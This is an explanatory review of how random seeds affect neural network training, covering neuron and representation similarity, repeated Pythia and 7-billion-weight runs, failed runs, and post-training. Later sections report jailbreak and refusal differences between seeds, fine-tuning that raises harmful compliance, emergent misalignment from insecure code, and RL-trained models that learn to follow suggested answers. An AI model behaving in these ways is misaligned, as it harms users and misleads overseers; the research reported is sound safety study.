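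Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons shared by five copies of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. They varied the seed because it was the smallest possible change, so the result would give a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect after larger changes. For every neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. Searching so many neurons will turn up some good matches by chance, so they subtracted from each match's correlation the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of the other model's neurons.

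Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, about 1.3 percent, exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average. The share was 4.2 percent in the small version. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 cutoff is arbitrary, but neurons that passed it tended to match about equally well in all four other models. Most had a clear function. Some responded to a particular letter, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another made the model less likely to predict a year.

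*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling the neurons shared across runs significantly raised the loss. These neurons appeared early in training, and more than 80 percent were still shared at later checkpoints.

Runs agree more when researchers compare groups of components. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) measured how each of the 16 attention heads in a very small language model affects the prediction of different tokens. They then mapped the tokens, placing those that involve the heads in similar ways close together. In all four seeds, the same types of token, such as numbers and word endings, tended to occupy the same parts of the map, with some differences in detail.

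### What a similarity score measures

Researchers often compare how networks arrange the same set of inputs, which avoids having to match their units. A layer turns each input into a list of numbers, its *representation*, which can be treated as a point in space. One common score, *neighbour overlap*, is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. With 1,001 inputs and k = 10, unrelated networks would score about 1 percent. Another score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), uses the distances between all the points. It is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size.

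Two networks can behave identically even when their internal representations have low similarity. Suppose network A represents each picture with two numbers, p and q, and outputs p + q. Network B represents it with 10p and q/10, and its last layer multiplies these by 0.1 and 10, so it also outputs p + q.

| Picture | A's representation | B's representation | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
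| Y | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0, 2 | 0, 0.2 | 2 |

The picture nearest to X is Y in network A and Z in network B. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Plato to Aristotle* that more data does not remove this kind of difference in a simple linear network trained by idealised gradient descent. Weight decay does remove it, as it did for the two-weight network with output ab.

Conversely, networks with very similar representations can behave differently. Suppose two networks represent the colour and shape of every picture in exactly the same way, but the last layer of one uses the colour and the last layer of the other uses the shape. Their similarity score is perfect, yet they give opposite answers for a blue circle. Rare inputs also have little effect on an average. In a test with 10,000 pictures, the neighbours of a single blue circle make up one ten-thousandth of the overlap score,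 and a test without blue circles cannot detect a difference in how the networks represent them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The boldest claim of convergence concerns networks that differ in much more than the seed. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared models trained on images with models trained on text, giving pictures to one and their captions to the other. They found that larger models were more alike in which items they represented as close together. They proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they likened to Plato's ideal forms.

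These models are more independent of each other than two runs that differ only in their random seed, though people produced both the photographs and the text the models learn from. Researchers dispute whether the agreement is specific enough to support the hypothesis.

Part of the apparent agreement could be due to chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that similarity scores tend to rise with a network's size even without real agreement. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions and measured the scores that mismatched pairs produced by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

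Shi and colleagues think the correction may have produced part of that result. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting it, and the CKA expected by chance can grow faster with model size than that highest score does. In one family of language models, this procedure turned a rising trend into a falling one. When Shi and colleagues corrected the scores at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

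Measured agreement also depends on the number of test items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested models on up to a million image-text pairs, and the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell sharply as the set grew. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the test becoming harder. Among a thousand pictures, a dog's ten nearest neighbours might be any other dogs, whereas among a million they might all be the same breed in the same pose. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable. The models therefore seem to agree much more on broad groupings than on fine distinctions.

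*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for global agreement using a different measure, based on the set of links that connects all the items with the shortest total length. Larger models shared more of these links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the local measure.

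Other critics accept that the models are similar but reject the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the "reality" in the hypothesis is a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation and so cannot be what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between models cannot show what their representations are about. Two networks that both rely on colour would have similar representations of the red circles and blue squares, even if the developer wanted them to represent shape.

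### Attention profiles and shared descent

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) ranked the tokens in each of 850 documents by how much attention they receive from all of a model's heads combined, then correlated the rankings from different models.

| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
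| Same family, different size | 0.89 |
| Same recipe, different seed (Pythia) | 0.82 |
| Different laboratory and data | 0.76 |

A new seed thus appears to change the profile more than instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The comparison is uneven because the seed pairs covered longer stretches of text and included some very small models, which agree less. The ten largest Pythia models in the seed comparison, with 410 million weights each, had an average correlation of 0.90, still below 0.97.

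A likely reason is that an instruction-tuned model starts with its base model's weights, including the effects of chance during pretraining, while a model with a new seed starts from scratch. The result also shows the limits of similarity scores, since a base model and its instruction-tuned version can have nearly the same attention profiles but respond very differently to the same request.

Maiorca and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that models with similar predictions must depend on each input token to a similar degree. Attention profiles roughly track this dependence, so they may agree largely because the models make similar predictions, and this agreement does not require the same circuits. Agreement was lower on unusual text, such as random strings of DNA letters, where the average correlation between two models was 0.41, compared with 0.76 on natural documents.

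### Agreement at different levels of detail

Agreement between seeds generally falls as the description becomes more detailed, but not at every step.

| What researchers compared | Networks | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Five language models | Standard deviation of about 0.008 |
| Answers on ordinary test images | Image classifiers about 90 percent accurate | Any two agree on about 89 percent |
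| Accuracy on swapped sentences in HANS | 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT | Anywhere from 0 to 66 percent |
| Previous-token heads | Nine small Pythia models | Same timing, but in layer 3 or 4 |
| Single neurons | Five copies of GPT-2 | 1 to 5 percent have a close match |
| Weights | Image classifiers | Almost never the same |

The figures come from different networks and scales, so they are not points on a single curve. Part of the decline follows from logic, because runs that agree at a finer level must also agree at the coarser ones, but not the reverse. Agreement on loss is the least informative, because training pushes every run towards a low loss.

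The BERT models are an exception. Their accuracy on HANS varied far more than the workings of an attention head, even though accuracy is the coarser description. This is possible because networks can share a part, such as a head, but use it differently. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about similarity scores. With some tests, any pair that passes the stronger one also passes the weaker one, but other tests are not ordered in this way, and a pair can pass either one and fail the other. Single neurons are another exception, since all five GPT-2 models share a detail as fine as a neuron that responds after a comma.

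Biologists find a similar pattern. In *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, Orgogozo (2015) writes that individual mutations are unpredictable but that some predictability emerges at higher levels over long periods. Agreement can also extend to fairly fine details, because separate mutations in the same genes have often produced similar traits in different species, as they did in many of Lenski's populations.

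Traits that look alike can also work differently. Some salamanders and chameleons both catch insects by shooting out their tongues. According to Nautilus, the salamander *Hydromantes* fires its tongue with muscles that its ancestors used to pump air into their lungs, while chameleons, which have lungs, launch theirs with a piece of collagen. The salamander's tongue takes less than 5 milliseconds and the chameleon's takes 20, so the difference in mechanism affects performance, as it does with the Clock and Pizza methods.

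## What repeated pretraining of language models shows

The Pythia seeds in which Trott found matching attention heads come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection of repeated pretraining runs. Pythia originally had one run of each size, and *PolyPythias* added nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of 45 new runs. Fine-tuning experiments like McCoy's start every run from one pretrained model, so they cannot show how much variation comes from pretraining.

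### Fifty runs of Pythia

Each run trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of English text. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The training software shuffles whole documents before cutting the text into sequences of equal length, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order.

On most tests, accuracy varied with a model's size but very little with its seed. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity. The probes' scores rose at similar stages in every run, starting around step 1,000 and mostly levelling off by step 10,000.

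The models' individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models choose each of four options equally often, they agree on 25 percent of questions by chance. A kappa of 0.5 then means they give the same answer to 62.5 percent of questions. On multiple-choice science questions, kappa between models trained with different seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong default answers.

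They also compared each run's checkpoints with its own final model. At step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through training, this kappa was also about 0.5. A checkpoint from that stage therefore agreed with its run's final answers only about as much as a finished model from another seed did. The comparison slightly favours the other seed, because a finished model has learned more than an early checkpoint, but it suggests that later training determined many of the answers.

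Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the model with 410 million weights, were outliers. Van der Wal and colleagues found them by flagging any run whose accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. These were also the only two runs with loss spikes.

A third method used only the weights. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics such as the overall size and variance of the weights at every checkpoint, then fitted a model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs moved through the states in order, but the two outliers skipped one and later returned to an earlier state. The outliers departed from the normal order long before their test scores fell.

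The method could have helped developers stop bad runs early, but it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably. Its success is also hard to judge from ten runs, because one very poor run accounts for most of the variation in their accuracy.

### Measuring how far two models' predictions differ

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the full probabilities that Pythia models assign to the next token, whereas multiple-choice answers show only which option a model prefers. It measures the difference between models with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart.

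Suppose that only "tea" or "coffee" can follow "a cup of".

| Model | "tea" | "coffee" | KL divergence from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 bits |
| C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.62 bits |

To compare A with B, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for each word, then averages the results using A's probabilities:

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.6) = 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.48.

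C is further from A than B is, because C gives "coffee" almost no probability, while A gives it a fifth. A multiple-choice test would still count A and C as agreeing, since both give "tea" the highest probability.

### Four phases of convergence and divergence

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this divergence over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on. They used five seeds at each size and found four phases:

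1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, so the seeds differ little.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is but mostly ignore the context. The seeds become much more alike.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, the models begin to use context, and the seeds move sharply apart.
4. After step 2,000, the seeds slowly become more alike again.

The third phase is surprising because every model's loss keeps falling, so the models get closer to the true probabilities while getting further from each other. This can happen if they learn different things first. For example, two models might start by giving "tea" and "coffee" equal probability in every context. One then learns that "a pot of" usually precedes "tea", and the other learns that "a shot of espresso" is a kind of coffee. Both have improved, but their predictions now differ in both contexts.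 Their predictions will match again once each model has learned both facts.

The fourth phase starts at about the time models form *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but acknowledge that the changing learning rate may also have affected their results. The learning rate stops rising and starts to fall at about the same time, which could by itself make the seeds more alike. Separating the two explanations would require runs with a different learning-rate schedule.

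Larger models grew alike more quickly in the fourth phase. The smallest models never did, and they finished training about as far apart as they had started. Seed 3, one of the two outliers, was in the 410-million-weight group and probably made that group's models look less alike than they otherwise would have.

Agreement also depended on the word. Seeds converged well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on infrequent tokens they ended further apart than they started. This is likely because a common word appears in so many contexts that their order hardly matters, while a rare word gives the model few examples to learn from. The last two phases also appear in *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of repeated BERT runs whose checkpoints begin too late to show the first two.

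### Ten models with 7 billion weights

The ten models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained are much larger than any Pythia model in these experiments. All ten were trained on the same data in the same order. Each run took 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about two and a half days, on 256 A100 graphics processors. That is about 15,300 processor-hours per run and 153,000 for all ten.

Madaan and colleagues measured how much the models' scores varied, but not how often two models answered the same question differently. The last column below gives the most the scores would vary if the models' errors were independent, calculated as for the HANS scores.

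| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between seeds | Limit for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |

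On the first four tests, the spread is below the limit, so the scores are no evidence that some seeds produced better models. COPA scores vary most because the test has only 100 questions. On MMLU, the spread is above the limit, even though the models were only guessing. One possible reason is that a guessing model favours a particular answer letter, which would make its errors on different questions correlated.

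Madaan and colleagues found less noise when they replaced accuracy with the probability a model gives its chosen answer. On ARC-Challenge, average accuracy was 46 times its standard deviation between seeds, while the average probability was 382 times its standard deviation. The lower noise makes it easier to detect a small effect of a change in training.

### Three seeds for each of 25 datasets

A developer choosing training data needs to know whether a difference between two models comes from the data or from the seed. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets ("data recipes") at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. They used three seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order.

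All three seeds finished training only at the largest size, 1 billion weights, where each model was trained on up to 100 billion tokens. At smaller sizes, the second and third seeds stopped after a quarter of the planned computation. The suite is therefore most useful for studying seeds at the largest size. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses those models to study the results of safety training after separate pretraining runs.

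For some datasets, the standard deviation between the largest models was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. If one dataset is truly 2 points better than another, and scores are normally distributed with this standard deviation across seeds, a developer who trains one model on each dataset will pick the worse dataset 24 percent of the time. Averaging three models per dataset reduces this to 11 percent.

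Magnusson and colleagues also tested whether small models could identify the better dataset. Rankings of models with 150 million weights correctly predicted about 80 percent of comparisons between models with 1 billion weights. Some of the errors may come from noise in the larger models' results, which were averages of only three runs.

### Runs that fail

These studies mostly describe runs that worked. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the design of the smallest GPT-2, changing only the initial weights and the data order, and three of them converged badly. Oskin measured quality by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 19 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 19 tokens. The five good runs had perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the three failures had 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

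The reported variation depends heavily on which runs a researcher keeps:

| Runs included | Average perplexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 22.7 | 7.1 |
| The five that Oskin kept | 19.2 | 0.27 |
| The best four | 19.1 | 0.05 |

Removing the three failed runs makes the standard deviation 26 times smaller. One of the five remaining runs is noticeably worse than the rest, and removing it too would reduce the standard deviation by another factor of five.

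The rule that van der Wal and colleagues used to find outliers would have worked poorly here. The worst run raises the average to 22.7 and makes the standard deviation so large that the rule would flag only that run. The run with a perplexity of 21.6 would even look slightly better than average. A rule based on the median would be less affected by the worst run.

Oskin listed all eight runs and excluded the failed ones on quality alone, before measuring how easy the models were to interpret. This precaution mattered because the failed models scored higher on one measure of interpretability, how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it, and choosing the model with the highest score would have meant choosing a failed one.

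*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports a similar failure rate, with five usable models from nine seeds. In one of the four failed runs, the early layers kept almost no variety in their internal activity, while in another the middle layers had far too much. The two papers' results are similar enough that the papers may share some runs, so it is safer not to add their counts together.

Three failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 9 to 76 percent. The rate is also specific to Oskin's training recipe, which used batches of 16 sequences compared with Pythia's 1,024. Smaller batches make each step noisier, which may have contributed to the failures. Other small models seem much more reliable. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.04 in perplexity across three seeds at 135 million weights. If each run had been as likely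 to fail as Oskin's, there would have been only a 24 percent chance that all three succeeded.

Researchers can reasonably leave out failed runs when they are studying models that someone would release. A developer who saw a perplexity of 39.5 would restart the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint, as the K2-Horizon team did after loss spikes. But the probability they estimate depends on both the recipe and the developer's rule for rejecting runs. A researcher who wants to know how often the recipe itself produces an outcome has to count the failed runs too.

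### How the models can be both stable and different

The findings of stability mostly concern averages, such as the loss over a large body of text or the score on a whole test. As with Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, equal scores can hide different answers. Suppose that two models each get 40 of 80 four-option questions right:

| Answers | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 30 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 20 |
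| Only the first model right | 10 |
| Only the second model right | 10 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 10 |

The models give the same answer to only 50 of 80 questions, or 62.5 percent, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. Fehlauer and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since the seeds differ most on rare words, while common words make up much of any text and strongly influence its average loss.

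Narrower tests can also vary more than broad ones. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining that begins with a short warm-up on sequences of nested brackets. Three ordinary models with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over ten general tests. The bracket warm-up raised this average by 1.7 to 2.0 points for every seed.

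Its effect on one category of grammar, the use of quantifiers such as "every" and "no", was −8.7 points with the first seed, +3.9 with the second and −0.3 with the third. A researcher with only the first seed could have concluded that the brackets damaged this skill. The effect also varied widely between checkpoints of the same run, so the three seeds may not differ in any lasting way. Either way, one final checkpoint would not have been enough to measure the effect.

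### Extending the results to larger models

Even the largest of these studies used runs far smaller than the largest pretraining runs. K2-Horizon's biggest model has about 50 times as many weights as Madaan and colleagues' models and was pretrained on about 70 times as many tokens. Some trends suggest that larger models will vary less. Pythia's larger models, for example, became more alike faster. Madaan and colleagues also found that the spread in scores stayed roughly constant as their models improved, which they take as a sign that their estimates may hold for longer training.

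The evidence about failed runs is less encouraging. Both of Pythia's outliers were among the ten largest models. If every run had been equally likely to be an outlier, the chance of this would have been only about 4 percent. But two runs are too few to show that larger models are less stable. Developers of very large models also watch their runs closely and intervene when the loss spikes.

Researchers have also measured different things at 410 million and 7 billion weights. The Pythia studies compare individual answers and predictions, while Madaan and colleagues report only the spread of scores. Madaan and colleagues also kept the data order fixed, so their results leave out one common source of variation. Other researchers could fill part of the gap by comparing the ten models question by question, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints were not publicly available.

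The ten models also stopped training too early to test some skills, such as answering standard MMLU questions. A skill that appears only in larger or longer runs might vary a great deal between seeds, and these experiments would not show it.

Repeating larger runs would answer these questions, but researchers often have other uses for the computation. *SPICE* (2026), a study of spreading pretraining across many machines, used one seed per configuration and used the computation saved to find better training settings. As a guide to the likely noise, it cites another study that found a standard deviation in loss of at most 0.011 across four seeds at 134 million weights. That figure helps judge small differences in loss at that size, but it does not show how often larger models would differ on a rare word or a particular question.

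## Repeating pretraining before the same safety training

The language models most people use have been through post-training, which could erase or preserve differences between pretraining runs. Testing which happens requires the historical difference design from biology, in which lineages with different pasts all enter the same new environment. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, by Chang, Kuo and colleagues, applies this design to refusals, in which a model declines a harmful request.

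### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues started with the 1-billion-parameter models from *DataDecide*, which cover 25 datasets with three pretraining seeds each. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, with a different post-training seed each time, producing 150 models. The models first learned to imitate demonstrations, some of them about safety, and then learned which of two answers to prefer. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

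Each model answered 3,212 test prompts 20 times each, all of which a safe model should refuse, and a classifier labelled every answer as a refusal or not. A model's *refusal profile* is its list of refusal rates, one per prompt. A high correlation between two profiles means the models tend to refuse the same prompts, even if one refuses more often overall.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate. If the true rate is 50 percent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues estimated each model's *reliability*, the correlation to expect between two separate sets of 20 answers from that model. They correlated the profiles from two halves of its answers and adjusted for the smaller samples. If the halves have a correlation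 of h, then

reliability = 2h / (1 + h),

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

On the dataset Chang and colleagues studied most, reliabilities ranged from 0.935 to 0.953, and models with the same base model had an average measured correlation of 0.930. If both reliabilities are 0.945, the corrected value is 0.930/0.945 = 0.984. The correction also worked as expected when they repeated post-training with the same base model and seed, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The measured correlation was then 0.945 and the corrected one was 0.9999.

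| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts one model answers at least 90% of the time that the other does too |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 75% |
| Dataset, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 61% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 59% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new dataset lowered it by only another 0.032. The kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets. Much of the agreement in the bottom row probably comes from prompts that nearly every model refuses or nearly every model answers. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, the gap between the first two kinds of pair grew from 0.210 to 0.525 when Chang and colleagues statistically removed the effects of features that recurred across many prompts.

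The gap was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and it hardly changed when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data. To check whether the classifier had exaggerated the gap by making the same mistakes on near-identical answers, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The uncorrected gap was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's, so the classifier may have inflated the gap but probably did not create it.

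### Repeating a run from its own seed

Models trained from the same base model share both its pretraining seed and its trained weights. To find out which of these makes them agree, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed. The reruns had the same initial weights and data order, but the processors could round differently. In a short test, runs from this seed had slightly different weights after one step. By the end of the first full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94 percent of the distance between the original's and those of a run with another seed.

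After safety training, models from separate runs of the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844. On the same dataset, the average was 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Repeating the seed therefore raised the average correlation by only about 18 percent as much as sharing a base model did.

The reruns used different hardware and software from the original, but this does not seem to explain the low agreement. The two reruns correlated only slightly more with each other (0.851) than with the original (0.839 and 0.842), and that difference could be due to the choice of prompts.

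Chang and colleagues also trained two partial reruns. One combined the first base model's initial weights with the second's data order, and the other did the reverse. Pairs that shared only the initial weights or only the data order had a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

A seed number does not reliably predict what a run will produce, because small rounding differences can grow during training and lead to a different model. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a one-bit change to a single weight had this effect. Models built on the same base model agree because they start from the result of the same pretraining run.

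Repeating the seed may still have a small effect, but the evidence is weak because every rerun copied the same base model. On harmless prompts, the correlation was instead lower for the same seed (0.819) than for different seeds (0.851).

The reruns don't show when during pretraining the refusal profile is settled. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one run that differed only in their last 1 percent of tokens refused differently after identical post-training. Late changes can therefore affect refusals, but those branches were trained on different data, which is a bigger change than a new rounding error.

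### Which prompts a model refuses, and how many

The dataset affected how often a model refused much more than it affected which prompts the model refused. In Chang and colleagues' analysis, the dataset accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the models' average refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent. These shares are imprecise, and the dataset's could be anywhere from 12 to 70 percent.

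The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. If one dataset made every model refuse each prompt 10 percentage points more often, the average refusal rate would rise but the correlations would stay the same.

Even a dataset's average rate is hard to estimate from one model. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the result contradicted the six-model averages 23 percent of the time. A single model's rate typically differed from its dataset's average by 3.4 points, about as much as the datasets typically differed from each other.

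The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, Chang and colleagues took the model from one post-training seed and searched the 75 models from the other seed for the most similar profile. The search found the right run every time, and it still did so 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. A similar search for the right dataset succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

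All these models have at most 1 billion weights, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning. Longer or more intensive post-training might erase more of the pretraining run's influence, or add more variation of its own.

### Biases and harmful answers after fine-tuning

Studies of other traits usually repeat only the fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, or systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much to allocate for some purpose, sometimes first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

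Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose released fine-tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. The biases varied somewhat more between seeds than factual knowledge did, but the overall pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data. They found the same with versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

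This finding agrees with the refusal results, but it cannot separate the effect of the pretraining recipe from the effect of the particular run. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and data, and the experiment used only one run of each. Another run of OLMo might have a noticeably different pattern of biases.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on each of two general-purpose instruction datasets, with five seeds per combination. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. This share rose substantially in all four combinations, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, it was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

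Some of that 9-point difference is probably noise. With 440 requests and a rate near 0.78, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of up to √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or about 2 points, so five runs would typically span nearly 5 points. The 9-point gap was also the widest in the study, which makes it better evidence that a single run measures safety imprecisely than that some seeds produce much less safe models. Fraser and colleagues note, for instance, that a researcher with only one fine-tuned Llama model could have reached the wrong conclusion about whether a higher temperature makes its answers more harmful.

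### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. The best-known example uses code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Eleven of its 12 models have results for two seeds. The table shows four of these eleven models. Positive numbers mean that the insecure code made the model more misaligned.

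| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

Two of the 11 models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three did so with only one seed, a result the paper labels "inconsistent". That label depends partly on the cutoff for significance. Llama-3.1-70B barely missed the cutoff with the first seed, and its effect was in the same direction with both. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives a clearer reason not to rely on one run, because its effect changed direction between seeds, although both effects were small.

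In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the result of one narrow fine-tuning by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test questions beforehand. Both results suggest that the starting model determines much of the outcome. However, the first result does not measure how much ordinary reruns would differ, because the training schedule changed between runs.

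### Repeated reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model samples the answers it is trained on. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the condition. Each condition had three seeds, as did a control without suggestions.

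Soubki and colleagues then gave the models wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed the answer. One of three runs trained with 50 percent accurate suggestions followed almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of three at 75 percent and two of three at 90 percent. None of the runs trained with less accurate suggestions, or without any, did so.

A model that cannot yet do the arithmetic can earn reward quickly by following a suggestion that is usually right. A run that samples such answers early may therefore come to rely on suggestions before it learns to calculate, while another learns to calculate first. Three seeds per condition are enough to show that the outcome varies, but not whether it is more likely at 75 percent than at 50.

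To track how the habit spread, Soubki and colleagues used the *Price equation*, which evolutionary biologists use to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait. Let s be an answer's score for the trait and ω its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score of a given answer never changes,

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s.

Suppose that 40 percent of a model's answers follow the suggestion (s = 1) and 60 percent do not (s = 0). A training step multiplies the probability of answers that follow it by 1.15 and the probability of the others by 0.90. The covariance between s and the multiplier is 0.4 × 1.15 − 0.4 = 0.06, so the share of answers that follow the suggestion rises from 40 to 46 percent.

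Averaged over seeds, the equation's estimates were within 0.016 of the measured change. However, the equation accounts for change without forecasting it, so it can track the habit's spread through one run but not explain why the habit failed to spread in the next.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how reinforcement learning will change a model's behaviour from the model's state before that training. Its formula makes the push towards a behaviour in each batch proportional to π × Ā, where π is the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour and Ā is their average advantage in reward. If two behaviours have the same advantage but one appears in 10 percent of answers and the other in 1 percent, the first gets ten times the push. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning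 could magnify an initially barely visible difference between two pretraining runs.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such frameworks are about why traits spread, and measuring how often a trait does so still takes repeated runs.

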